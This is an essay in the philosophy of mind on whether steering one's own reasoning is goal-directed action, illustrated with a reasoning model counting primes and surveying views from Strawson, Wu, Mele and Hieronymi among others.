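# Whether directing one's own reasoning counts as goal-directed action

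## The question and the terms it needs

A person working on a problem also has to manage her own thinking. She picks a place to start, goes back over a line that looks wrong, and at some point decides that she has done enough. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is action in the sense that picking up a pencil is action. The question now also arises for some AI systems, which write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Directing one's reasoning means choosing what to think about next, when to verify a step and when to stop. It does not include the conclusion, which a thinker does not choose in the same way. For example, someone who counts carefully does not choose the total.

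An invented example illustrates all of this. A user asks a reasoning model how many prime numbers lie between 100 and 150. The model writes down eleven candidates: 101, 103, 107, 109, 113, 119, 127, 131, 137, 139 and 149. It then writes that 119 is worth checking, divides it by 7, gets exactly 17, and drops it from the list. It writes that no more checks are needed and answers "ten", which is correct.

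The model made three decisions. It decided what to consider, by listing likely primes one at a time when it could have started from every number in the range and crossed out the multiples of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. It decided when to verify, by going back to 119 but not to 113 or 137. It also decided when to stop, which was somewhat risky because it had not checked the other ten numbers on the list or looked for primes it might have left out. Checking each number would have taken at most five short divisions, because a composite number below 150 always has a prime factor no larger than 11 (13 × 13 is 169).

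"Decided" is a loaded word to apply to a program. For now it means only that the text could have continued in several ways at that point and continued in one of them. Much of the dispute is about whether the word should mean more than that.

### How a model comes to write such a text

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs again on the slightly longer text. In the notation of Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, the probability of the $i$-th token is

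$$\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<i}$ is everything the model has written so far, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The important part is $y_{<i}$. Whatever the model has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. When the list of eleven is complete, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to a continuation that announces "eleven" and 0.3 to one that starts a check (the figures are made up). One draw goes to the check, the words "119 deserves a check" enter the text, and from then on a division by 7 is a likely thing to follow.

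These probabilities initially come from imitation. Developers train the model to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the model therefore learns to continue a text as a human would. That writing includes many examples of people doubting their arithmetic and rechecking it.

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer and uses to reach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, illustrates its effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought replied "sugar cube" at once and then explained how each line fitted, by which point its reasons could no longer change the answer. A system with one went through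 the lines first, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and settled on the coffee bean.

A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which improves a system by letting it try things and rewarding what works. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each moment the learner is in some state and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. In a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, the action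 is the next token, and the policy is the set of next-token probabilities in the formula above. Huang and colleagues therefore write the model as $\pi$, the customary letter for a policy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained its reasoning models, gives a concrete case. For each question, the early version called R1-Zero produced sixteen attempts. A simple program scored each attempt for a correct final answer and for the required layout, with the reasoning inside one pair of markers and the answer inside another. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The training procedure then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

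$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose, ignoring layout, that twelve of sixteen attempts at the primes question end in "ten" and earn 1, while four end in "eleven" and earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a score of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and those in attempts with negative scores less probable. Each score applies to the whole attempt, so the check on 119 isn't rewarded separately. It becomes more common if attempts that contain a check end in the right answer more often than attempts that don't.

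This was enough to produce a good deal of checking. R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Its chains of thought grew longer and came to include verifying, reflecting and exploring other approaches, none of which DeepSeek had explicitly taught. At one stage the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over its work.

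### Steering in real chains of thought

Researchers who study these texts already separate the steps that steer the reasoning from the other steps. The labelling instructions in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) sort each step into one of four types (Propose, Deduce, Verify and Backtrack) and have no label for stopping. A Propose step turns to a new angle, while a Deduce step merely carries out what the step before it set up. A Verify step pauses to double-check without yet giving up the current path, and a Backtrack step rejects that path and retreats. In the primes example, the sentence that singles out 119 is a Verify step, the division is a Deduce step, and striking 119 off the list is a Backtrack step.

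In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined a real chain of thought structured much like the invented one. A smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits and headed for an answer of 20. Then it decided to recheck. It converted the number to decimal, got 419,430, calculated from that a length of 19, and noticed the conflict with its earlier figure. After going over its arithmetic again, it found that the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

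Bogdan and colleagues tested whether a given sentence in a model's reasoning, such as a decision to recheck, changes the final answer. They generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second batch, they kept only those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, then measured how far the two groups' final answers diverged. Sentences in which the model planned, or expressed doubt and backtracked, shifted the answers more than sentences in which it recalled facts or calculated.

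A cruder test ranks the sentences differently. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, and the calculating sentences shift the answer most. The two results are compatible because a calculation may be almost certain to happen once the model has decided to do it. In the primes example, finding that 119 is 7 × 17 changes the count from eleven to ten, but the model did that division because it had chosen to look at 119.

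The evidence is narrow. The main analysis used one model and twenty chains of thought on ten problems, which Bogdan and colleagues picked because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. Steering has the most room to affect the answer on problems like these, and it may make hardly any difference on easy ones.

Stopping is also visible in the text, because a reasoning model ends its thinking by producing a special closing marker, which is a token with a probability like any other. Huang and colleagues looked at where in a chain of thought the correct answer first appears. In one of their examples, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and continued for another 452 before closing. All three models they tested continued past the answer in over half of the correct responses. Huang and colleagues take this as a failure to stop at the right time. That seems mostly fair, but a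 model can reach the right answer before it has good grounds to trust it, and some of the extra tokens may be checking that a careful person would also have wanted.

### Three questions

So these models do steer, at least in the sense that certain steps in the text redirect what follows. What sort of thing the steering is remains open, and three questions about it are easy to run together:

- Is directing one's reasoning an action at all?
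- Is it directed at a goal?
- Does it differ in kind from acting on states outside the thinker?

"Action" has a broad sense and a narrow one. In reinforcement learning, anything the policy selects is an action, including the choice to check 119 and each comma in the list. Philosophers usually require more, and define a mental action as something a thinker does with the mind, as opposed to a thought that merely occurs. The philosopher Antonia Peacocke, in *Mental Action*, counts adding 67 and 78 as a mental action if the person does it intentionally, and contrasts it with forgetting to do the dishes or having a song stuck in one's head. On her account, acting intentionally means using an idea of what one is doing to guide what happens. Some philosophers think that very little thinking meets this standard. Peacocke cites Galen Strawson, who holds that the most a thinker does is set her mind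 to a topic and wait for something to come. On that view, a person counting primes would turn her attention to 119, and the thought of 7 × 17 would then simply arrive.

Even if the primes model's check is an action, in whichever sense, it might not be directed at a goal. A choice is goal-directed if the chooser makes it because of an expected result, so that the choice changes when the result or its value changes. A habit is a response that a situation triggers and that persists even when its result is no longer valuable. Both can produce the same sentence about 119. The model may write it because 119 is a doubtful number and a wrong number would spoil the count, or because lists of numbers in its training tended to be followed by a check. To tell these apart, one would have to change the circumstances, for example by saying in the question that a rough figure will do or by supplying an already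 verified list, and see whether the check goes away.

Training by reward doesn't settle the matter, since reward can stamp in a habit as easily as it can teach the pursuit of an aim. And there is some evidence of habit. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied distilled reasoning models, which learn by imitating the chains of thought of another model, and compared two modes of reasoning: going straight ahead, and stopping to verify and revisit. Which mode the models used went with irrelevant features of the wording more than with the structure of the problem, and a difference as slight as "Let" or "To" could change the length and accuracy of the reasoning on the same question. By default the models backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt, and did too little of it on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped. Picking a mode is an action in the cheap sense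 every time. Much of it doesn't look like a choice that follows the expected result. (These are imitators, though, and the finding may not carry over to models that learned their checking through reward.)

Suppose the check on 119 passes the test, and the model makes it in order to get the count right. That still does not settle whether the check is the same kind of thing as acting on the world. Imagine a second model that can run programs and resolves the same doubt by sending 119 to a primality checker on a server. It has the same aim and gets the same result, but it has started a process on a machine that other people may own and depend on, while the first model has changed only its own text. One might think this is a difference of degree, since writing a token and sending a command are both outputs of one policy. Or one might follow Hanna and Corrado, who define thinking by the fact that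 it neither earns reward directly nor changes the external state. The first model could also be thoroughly goal-directed in how it counts yet have no aim beyond the written answer.

AI safety researchers have a practical reason to ask. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals using tools such as a web browser or a computer, and some designers hope to avoid the dangers of agents by building systems that only answer questions. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, describes a predictor that estimates how probable events are and pursues no goals of its own, with separate code to handle any searching or tool use. LawZero wants to rule out "implicit agency", goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in the answers. But a system that is good at hard questions probably has to manage its own thinking, and the essay *Why Tool AIs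 Want to Be Agent AIs* counts the amount of computation spent on a question among the actions a system can take. The primes model has no tools and only answers questions. If its check on 119 is an action aimed at a goal, then a system that only answers questions can still act, and its designer needs to know whether that kind of action brings any of the dangers of agents.

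## Whether thinking is something the thinker does

On the standard account, an event is an action if someone does it intentionally under some description. In an example of Donald Davidson's that Peacocke repeats, a person turns on the lights in her house and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are two descriptions of one thing she did. She did it intentionally under the first description but not the second, and the first is enough to make it an action. If she had turned on the lights by stumbling against the switch, it would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been an action.

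This still allows a good deal of thinking to be intentional. When someone adds 67 and 78 and "145" comes to mind, that event is intentional as finding the sum but not as thinking of 145, because she didn't know the answer was 145 until she finished. Similarly, a person who tries to recall her last birthday party may remember a broken glass she didn't set out to remember, but she has still recalled the party intentionally. A person who deliberates about a job offer intends to make up her mind, though she can't intend at the outset to turn the offer down.

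What it takes to do something intentionally is less settled. The simplest answer is that an intention causes the event, but Davidson himself found a problem with it. In his example, a climber intends to drop his partner, and the intention makes him so nervous that his hands slip. The intention caused the fall, yet he didn't drop his partner intentionally. Peacocke concludes that no purely causal definition works. On her view, the intention that guides an action also sets the standard for whether the agent has succeeded. Causal theorists, including Alfred Mele, have to specify which kinds of causing count.

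Philosophers also disagree about very simple cases. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu (2013) imagines being asked who led Czechoslovakia when the Soviet Union invaded. He tries to recall, and judges that it was Dubček. Christopher Peacocke (not the Peacocke cited above) counts both the remembering and the judging as actions. Mele holds that remembering is never an action. Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, denies that either the remembering or the judging is an action. There is no similar dispute about whether grabbing a cup on request is an action.

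### Strawson's argument

Strawson compares thinking to ballistics, where a person launches something and then has no say in its flight. His argument runs roughly as follows. (Frankfort (2022), in *Action and Reaction*, spells out the first three steps for the case of silent speech.)

1. A thought is the particular thought it is because of its content.
2. To choose a thought's content, the thinker would have to intend that content, so she would already have it in mind.
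3. If she already has it in mind, it got there before she chose it. (Perhaps she chose it earlier still, but then the same question comes up about that choice, and so on without end.)
4. So contents arrive unchosen.
5. An event is an action only if the agent intentionally controls it. So the arrival of a thought is not an action.
6. The only actions left in thinking are those that prepare the way for thoughts to arrive.

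He tries this out on himself. He announces that he is about to think something, without yet knowing what, and the thought that comes is about swifts living on the wing. Setting himself to think something was an action of a sort, but he didn't control which thought came. Imagining is similar. One can specify a spangled pink elephant, but then one has to wait for the image to come. Calling the image's arrival an action would be like throwing a dart and calling its entry into the board a further action. He thinks the same is true of deliberation, since the pros and cons come up by themselves and sometimes won't stop. Even the final decision is a reflex on his view, though a rational one.

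Strawson allows that setting one's mind to a problem may well be an action, and he interprets this broadly. The thinker may silently picture key words, rehearse steps of an inference or refresh the image of a scene, and she may do these things repeatedly once she is under way. She may also drag her wandering mind back to its topic, halt thoughts that come too fast so that she can take them up again, or empty her mind to receive whatever comes. Strawson calls all of this catalytic, meaning that it helps thoughts along without producing them.

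Strawson's own list of actions includes much of what directing one's reasoning means. Someone who sets her mind to the number 119 has chosen what to think about next, and rehearsing an inference is one way to verify it. Stopping fits less well, because halting a rush of thoughts isn't the same as closing an inquiry. Strawson calls these actions "preparatory", which is an odd word for things that a thinker does all the way through.

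Strawson could answer that the idea of going back to 119 is itself a thought that arrived unchosen, like any other. That is surely true, but the idea of going for a walk also just occurs to people, and the walk is still an action. He would say that taking up the idea is a decision, and so a reflex. That applies to the walk as well. The person can also intend the check in full detail before she starts, because knowing which number she will check isn't the same as checking it. So the second step of the argument applies only to the result of the check, which she can't specify in advance without already having it.

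### Aiming at a thought one does not have yet

Mele grants Strawson a lot but still finds more action in thinking than Strawson does. In his example, as Frankfort reports it, a woman called Gail tries to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". Goat, gorilla and giraffe come to her without effort, and then she gets stuck. It occurs to her that these are all mammals. She turns to fish and gets goldfish, guppy and grouper, then to insects and gets gnat.

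Mele says that "goat" came to Gail and that its coming to mind was not something she did. The same goes for the other six animal names, so her thinking of the seven names is not an action. But bringing it about that she thinks of seven names is an intentional action, because she did things to make that happen, such as switching from mammals to fish. The same distinction applies to darts. Strawson is right that the dart's entering the board is not an action, but hitting the board is an action, which the player performs by throwing the dart.

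This comes from an ambiguity in the second step. A thinker might intend a content outright or only under a description. Gail intended to think of a fish beginning with "g" but did not intend to think of "guppy". Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, uses the example of dividing 288 by 12. The person wants the whole number that equals this but doesn't yet know that it is 24. If control required her to know the result beforehand, she could control the calculation only when she didn't need it. Seli calls this constraint unreasonable, which seems right.

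So a thinker can't pick out a new thought by its exact content, but she can aim at it under a description, which is all the standard account requires. How precisely she can aim depends on the description. "The whole number equal to 288 divided by 12" fits only one answer, while "something or other", in the swifts example, fits everything. Strawson's picture of a person waiting to see what turns up seems about right in the swifts case.

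### Automatic parts of controlled actions

According to the fifth step, whatever the agent doesn't control is not her action. Wu asks what actions would be left if one applied this consistently. Strawson counts silently picturing words and rehearsing inferences as genuine actions, yet they are cases of imagining and reasoning, which he has just ruled out. The same problem arises for bodily action. A person who reaches for a glass doesn't choose the path of her hand, its speed or the force of her grip. If automatic features make a thought a mere happening, they also make her reaching a mere happening.

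Wu traces the problem to three claims that each seem true on their own: much of what people do is automatic, an action is an exercise of the agent's control, and what is automatic is not under control. Together they seem to imply that there are no actions. He keeps all three by treating control as relative to what the agent intends.

His account starts from what he calls the Many-Many Problem. A mathematics student sitting an exam has a huge number of propositions in memory and could do many things with any one of them. She could use an axiom of set theory in her proof, think about how to typeset it, or put it in a song. To act at all, she has to pair one of many possible inputs with one of many possible responses. If she recalls the right axiom and builds a proof with it because she intends to solve the exam problem, she has acted. The selecting is part of the action, much as particular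 finger movements are part of tying a shoelace, so she doesn't need to survey her memories first and consciously pick one.

Write Φ for any type of behaviour, such as solving the problem or imagining an elephant. Wu's definitions then come to this:

- A person's Φ-ing is controlled with respect to Φ if and only if it is her carrying out a solution to the Many-Many Problem, given her intention to Φ.
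- Her Φ-ing is automatic with respect to Φ if and only if that is not the case.
- She is passive if her behaviour is automatic with respect to every type it falls under.

Suppose someone decides to imagine a pink elephant, and the elephant they imagine happens to face left. They control that it is a pink elephant, but the direction it faces is automatic. The imagining is still an action because they control some aspect of it. Similarly, a pianist who has practised a left-hand passage until it is automatic still controls which piece she plays, though she no longer controls the individual notes.

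Wu and Strawson agree on many of the facts. Strawson accepts that if the image fits the specification, one may say that the person produced it intentionally. He denies that there is control "in any further sense", and Wu replies that action doesn't require any further control. Part of this dispute seems verbal, but they also disagree about how much the intention guides thinking. Wu holds that the intention shapes which memory comes up while the thinking is going on, whereas a dart gets no more guidance after it leaves the hand. If Wu is right about memory, thinking is less like throwing a dart than Strawson supposes. Wu supports this claim with the plausibility of cases like the student's, not with an experiment.

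In *Reasoning and its limits*, Jenkins (2021) defends the same conclusion without relying on any particular theory of action. Suppose someone knows that if p then q, realises that p, and cannot help inferring q. Many philosophers think this shows that her reasoning is not an action, because how it goes isn't up to her. Jenkins considers several conditions on action that such reasoning might be thought to violate.

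An agent needn't form a prior intention for each part of an action. A pianist in the middle of a fast, familiar phrase doesn't form an intention to play one A with her ring finger, and a runner doesn't form one to cover the next few centimetres. So thinking could still be an action even though people seldom intend the particular inferences they draw. Action may instead require agents to control what they do at every moment. If they do this by performing another action, that action needs controlling too, and so on without end. If they do it without performing another action, it is mysterious how they do it. Jenkins answers that an action is itself an exercise of control, so agents don't need to control it a second time.

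A third candidate is that the agent must have the chance to do otherwise just before each part of an action. The person who infers q has no such chance, but neither does a sprinter in mid-stride, who will still be running an instant later whatever she tries.

The last candidate is harder to dismiss. A walker who turns right could have turned left, even if everything up to that moment had been the same. The inference could not have gone differently under the same condition. Jenkins replies that inferring and judging should be compared with arriving, not turning, because turning takes time and they are instantaneous. Given everything up to the moment the walker reaches the other side of the street, she cannot fail to arrive, yet crossing the street is still something she did. According to Jenkins, the underlying mistake is to expect each part of an action to be an action on its own.

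This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reasoning differs from walking in this respect. It is weaker against Strawson, who, as Jenkins notes, divides even kicking a ball into an act that starts it and a remainder that is not action. Jenkins does not refute someone who accepts that division. But the view is then no longer specific to thought, and most people would sooner give up the fifth step than deny that kicking a ball is an action.

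Jenkins does leave one difference between walking and reasoning in place. A walker can intend to arrive at the shops, whereas nobody reasons her way to a conclusion by intending to reach that very conclusion. (The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi explains this by separating the control a person has in acting on her own mind from the control she has in settling a question.)

### How thinking feels

Strawson also appeals to experience. When he thinks hard about something, he finds himself waiting for content to come, and he takes this as a sign that he does not make it come. Seli accepts the report but doubts that it supports the theory. If Strawson's belief that thoughts arrive on their own has changed how thinking feels to him, the feeling is not independent evidence for the belief.

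Seli cites experiments to show that beliefs can affect people's sense of control over their actions. In one, by Wegner and Wheatley, two people moved a cursor together around a screen of about fifty objects, and one of them secretly forced some of the stops. The other heard the name of the object they stopped on over headphones, and the closer the name came before a forced stop, the more strongly she rated the stop as intended. In another, Lynn and colleagues had people read essays against free will. Afterwards, the readers showed less of the usual tendency to perceive the interval between a voluntary act and its effect as shorter than it is.

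The warning is fair, but there is little evidence that it applies to Strawson. Both experiments concern bodily movements, not thoughts. Lynn and colleagues found the change only in the implicit sense of agency, not the explicit one, and a philosopher's account of his own thinking is presumably explicit. The worry also applies to Seli's own prediction. He expects that people without a theory would feel partly in charge of their reasoning, but believing that one is the author of one's thoughts could produce that feeling just as well. He ends up recommending that the debate not start from feelings, which seems sensible.

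### Silent speech and wandering minds

If deliberating is an action, a person presumably does it by doing other things. A basic action, like raising an arm, is one she doesn't do by doing anything else. A non-basic action, like attracting a waiter's attention, is one she does by means of basic ones. Frankfort argues that deliberating is non-basic and that, for many people, the basic actions in it are things they say to themselves. For example, someone asks herself whether it looks like rain, answers that it might, and tells herself to take an umbrella. She intended from the start to settle the matter, and that intention connects the remarks.

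Frankfort is responding to the philosopher Daniel Gregory, who argues that ordinary inner speech merely reacts to circumstances. In Gregory's example, a walker sees green leaves and finds the words "Spring's starting" in her head. She had no reason to produce them and made no effort. Frankfort accepts this account of the leaves example but denies that it fits the umbrella case. He says a person who has learned a language can speak without following a procedure, just as she can walk without following one. Silent speech uses the same system for planning movements as speech aloud, but the command to move is cancelled just before any sound comes out. He also uses Strawson's regress to argue that because a prior intention can't already contain the exact words, the speaker isn't carrying out a plan to say them, and saying them is a basic action.

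Gail's case raises a difficulty for this view. Frankfort agrees with Mele that "goat" comes to her and that its coming is not something she does. He also holds that saying the word that comes to mind is a basic action. But in silent speech it is hard to tell the word's coming to mind from the speaker's saying it. His answer has to be that the same event can be an action when it serves an intention and a mere happening when it doesn't, as when an arm goes up to call a waiter or in a spasm. Jenkins says something similar about inferences. Frankfort's claim is also limited to people who think in words, and he admits that his only evidence for it is that he is one of them.

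In *Mental actions*, a post about his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks a wandering mind, which philosophers often treat as the clearest case of passive thought, is about as active as a person strolling around an unfamiliar city. Neither has an overall goal, so the whole episode is not an action, but each turn along the way is. When one of the brain's attention networks rates another thought as more relevant to a person's concerns, she unconsciously decides to move her attention to it, and the topic shifts. The shift feels passive because she isn't aware of what prompted it, whereas the stroller can see the shop sign that drew her up a side street.

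Carruthers argues, however, that decisions are passive. In the experiment he relies on, people watch moving dots and press one of two keys to show whether the overall motion is to the right or to the left. Neural activity builds up separately for each option, with a good deal of noise, and people choose the option whose activity reaches a set level first. Carruthers takes deciding to be the crossing of that level, and he says it isn't an action because it takes no time and nobody controls it.

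The argument from time is weak, because arriving takes no time either, and people arrive at places on purpose. A reader's comment under the post raises another problem, which is that the build-up might count as part of the decision and so give it a duration. It is also unclear whether a choice between two keys works like decisions in general. But the level of evidence at which a person stops reflects a trade-off between speed and accuracy that depends on how the experimenters frame the task. So reaching that level might be passive, even though how much evidence she requires depends on what she is trying to do.

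### Who acts when someone counts primes

Suppose a person counts the primes in her head and takes the same steps as the model, from going back to 119 to concluding that there are ten. None of these philosophers discusses this case, so the table extrapolates from what they say about other cases.

| | Going back to 119 | The thought "7 × 17" | Concluding "ten" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strawson | An action, if she has to set her mind to it | Not an action | Not an action |
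| Mele | An action | Happens to her, but bringing it about is an action | Probably the same |
| Wu | An action | An action as factoring 119, automatic as thinking of 17 | The automatic end of an action |
| Jenkins | An action | An action, as part of the counting | An action, as part of the counting |
| Seli | An action | A non-basic action | A non-basic action |
| Frankfort | An action, if she does it by prompting herself | A basic action, if she says it to herself | A basic action, if she says it to herself |
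| Carruthers | The shift of attention is an action, the decision behind it is not | An action, as a piece of remembering | Probably not, if judging resembles deciding |

The steering step has the strongest claim to being something the thinker does. Even Strawson can count it as action, and Carruthers objects only to the decision that comes before it. Most of the disagreement is about the contents that come to mind and the conclusion, which are not part of directing one's reasoning.

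Stopping is harder to classify. She can decide in advance to check 119 and then stop, and if she does so, her stopping meets Wu's definition of control. Or she might just find that she is satisfied while ten numbers remain unchecked. Carruthers would describe this as a threshold being crossed, and Strawson would call it a reflex.

For most of these philosophers, the verdicts depend on her intention to get the count right, which guides her attention and makes a wrong total a failure by her own standard. The model wrote down the same steps, but they are actions in this sense only if something in the model does what her intention does.

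## Steering an inquiry and reaching its conclusion

The person counting primes can intend to go back to 119, but she can't intend to conclude that it is composite, at least not before the division gives her grounds to. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, distinguishes managerial control, which a person has in acting on her own mind, from evaluative control, which she has in settling a question.

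### Managing a belief and settling a question

People have managerial control over things like cars and coffee cups, which they can act on to match their idea of how those things should be. They can treat their own minds this way too. In one of Hieronymi's examples, someone can't sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home through a storm, so she phones them. If they answer, she comes to believe they are safe, as she wanted. Her reason for calling was that this belief would let her sleep, and that reason is not evidence that her friends are safe.

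In evaluative control, by contrast, a person changes her belief by reconsidering the question it answers. Suppose someone thinks the drive to the airport will take forty-five minutes, then learns that she has to leave at rush hour and concludes that it will take an hour. Her belief changes along with her answer, without her doing anything to the belief itself. Hieronymi thinks the connection between settling a question and believing the answer is tighter than the one between deciding and acting. A person can decide to raise her arm and fail because it has gone numb, but she can't conclude that the drive will take an hour and then fail to believe it.

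Each kind of control goes with its own kind of reason:

- A constitutive reason for believing something is one that the thinker takes to bear on whether it is true.
- An extrinsic reason is one that she takes to show only that the belief would be good to have.

The same fact can be both evidence for a belief and a practical reason to hold it. If today is Friday and a student's exam is on Wednesday, she has time to study, which is evidence that she will do well. The exam date also leaves her a weekend that she will enjoy more if she believes she will do well, though that benefit isn't evidence that she will.

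### What money can buy

Suppose someone offers the person counting primes £1,000 to believe that 119 is prime, just after she has found that it is divisible by 7. The money is an excellent reason to want the belief, but it can convince her only that it would be nice to think 119 is prime. To acquire the belief, she would have to do something to herself, such as taking a hypothetical belief-inducing pill. Hieronymi makes the same point with a case in which a person's life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but she thinks he is guilty and is a terrible liar.

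An offer of money for finding out whether 119 is prime would be different, because she could accept it and do the division. Even the original offer gives her some reason to investigate before she has divided, in the hope that 119 turns out to be prime. Hieronymi describes this as a division of labour in which extrinsic reasons can support starting and continuing an investigation, but only its findings can support a particular conclusion.

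Bernard Williams thought that the obstacle to believing at will went deeper than lacking a knack, as most people do for wiggling their ears. If someone could acquire beliefs at will, he argued, she would know that she had acquired them regardless of their truth, and then she couldn't regard them as beliefs. Jonathan Bennett answered with an imaginary people, the Credamites, who can will themselves into a belief and immediately forget having done so. Bennett agreed with Williams's conclusion but admitted that he had no better argument for it.

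Hieronymi accepts that there could be Credamites, but argues that they make themselves believe very quickly rather than believe at will. In *Believing at Will* (2009), she compares this to making soup. Someone who could make soup just by deciding that there should be some would have an easier time than other cooks, but the soup would still be a product of her action, not a part of it.

She distinguishes a part of an action from its product by looking at cases where the action fails or is never carried out. Someone who decides to make soup can already be asked why dirtying a pot is worth it, even if they never start cooking. If a Credamite decides to believe that 119 is prime and the attempt fails, we can ask him why he wanted the belief, but not why he thinks 119 is prime, because he doesn't think so. His decision therefore didn't commit him to the truth of the belief, although it would have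 if believing were part of the action.

This is the best argument that steering and concluding differ in kind, because it doesn't depend on how hard it is to change a belief or how long it takes. A Credamite has as much power over his beliefs as anyone could want, and steering and concluding still differ for him.

### The check on 119

In the primes example, whether the reasoner should check 119 depends on such things as how long a division takes and how much a wrong total would matter. How to weigh these is a question for the theory of metareasoning. Her reason to conclude that 119 is composite is that 7 × 17 is 119. If the stakes double, she has more reason to check but no more reason to think that 119 is composite.

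But steering an inquiry involves evaluative control as well as managerial control. When she decides to check 119, she forms an intention, and Hieronymi argues that people form intentions by settling questions too. Here the question is whether to check. Reaching a conclusion also involves evaluative control, but it settles a question about what is true rather than what to do.

People can't always form an intention just because having it would be useful. In Hieronymi's example, a person sees that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, but she can't form the intention because she doesn't think retaliating is worth doing. She might have to rig her own bombs to explode at home if she doesn't launch them, which would give her a reason to retaliate. More often, a reward for an intention is also a reason for the act. If an employer wants a worker to intend to finish a job today, the worker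 can decide to finish it to please the employer. So paying someone to intend to check whether 119 is prime will usually get it checked, whereas paying her to believe that it is prime gives her no reason to think that it is.

In later work, Hieronymi argues that settling questions is the more basic of the two kinds of control. *Reflection and Responsibility* (Hieronymi, 2013) rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that people are responsible for their actions because they can reflect on themselves and change what they find. She points out that changing oneself is another intentional action, so it can't explain why people are responsible for intentional actions in the first place. If she is right, a thinker's ability to steer her thoughts isn't what fundamentally makes her responsible for them.

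Stopping is hard to classify because a single event is often both a practical decision ("that's enough checking") and the formation of a belief ("there are ten"). The person in the example had left ten numbers unchecked. That might be good enough for a pub quiz but not for a published table, so practical reasons seem to affect whether she concludes anything at all. Hieronymi could reply that practical reasons settle only whether to keep looking, and that if she stops before the grounds convince her, she has a best guess rather than a belief. That reply works well for 119, where the division settles the question. It works less well for the total, because hardly anyone checks everything, and how much checking a person finds convincing may itself depend on what is at stake.

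Jane Friedman raises a related problem in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), where "zetetic" means having to do with inquiry. Suppose someone wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has and spends an hour outside counting them. In that time she could learn many other things, about the traffic or the people going past. On a familiar view of belief, she may form any belief that her evidence supports. But if she wants to finish the count, she ought to do what finishing it requires, which means ignoring nearly all of this. The norms of inquiry can therefore forbid a judgement that the norms of belief permit. Friedman takes this conflict as a reason to rethink the norms of belief.

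If she is right, practical reasons apply to judgements as well as to the steps leading up to them, which makes the division of labour less tidy. But these reasons can only rule out taking up a question, without favouring any answer to it. The woman counting windows has a reason not to consider how many taxis have gone past, but no reason to think that three have gone past when she saw five. This is enough to preserve Hieronymi's distinction.

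### Is concluding something a thinker does?

These points about reasons don't show that steering an inquiry is active and reaching its conclusion is passive. Bianchi (2025) points out in *On Action and Integration* that philosophers often confuse being inactive with being passive. When acid burns a person's skin, she is passive, because something is done to her. When her bone marrow makes blood cells, she is inactive but not passive, because she doesn't make it happen and nothing is done to her. So even if a thinker doesn't choose the thought that 119 is composite, she needn't be passive in having it.

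Bianchi counts inferring something in the light of reasons as the person's own action. He ties such actions to the brain's executive functions, which hold information in working memory, suppress distractions and switch between tasks. A person uses much the same functions to direct her reasoning, so on this view, drawing the conclusion and steering towards it count as her own for the same sort of reason.

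Boyle (2011) goes further in *Active Belief*. He agrees that people have a kind of control over their beliefs, but he denies that this control consists in acting on them, whether by forming new beliefs or by changing old ones. He thinks believing is itself active, so a person who believes that 119 is composite is exercising her reason for as long as she believes it. He rejects the view that a judgement produces a belief and the thinker's activity then stops until the next judgement.

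Koziolek, in *Belief as an act of reason*, replies that this relies partly on an ambiguity. An "act of reason" could be an exercise of someone's rational capacities or an activity, which is a kind of event. Koziolek says belief isn't an activity but may still be an exercise of rational capacities. If that is right, much of Boyle's view is compatible with Hieronymi's, since she also counts believing as a form of agency and denies that it is an intentional action. Boyle seems to see the connection. In a 2010 review of the collection *Mental Actions*, Boyle discusses Hieronymi's essay "Two Kinds of Agency" alongside work on imagining and on listening, and suggests that philosophers should ask how many forms of being active there are before looking for a single theory of action.

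Kieran Setiya criticizes Hieronymi from the opposite side. One of his objections is that she doesn't properly distinguish believing from forming a belief. The distinction might seem to matter because believing is a state, not an action, while forming a belief is an event and might be an action. Hieronymi replies that her argument is the same if one replaces "believe" with "form the belief", because the person would still have to settle a question for reasons that they don't take to settle it.

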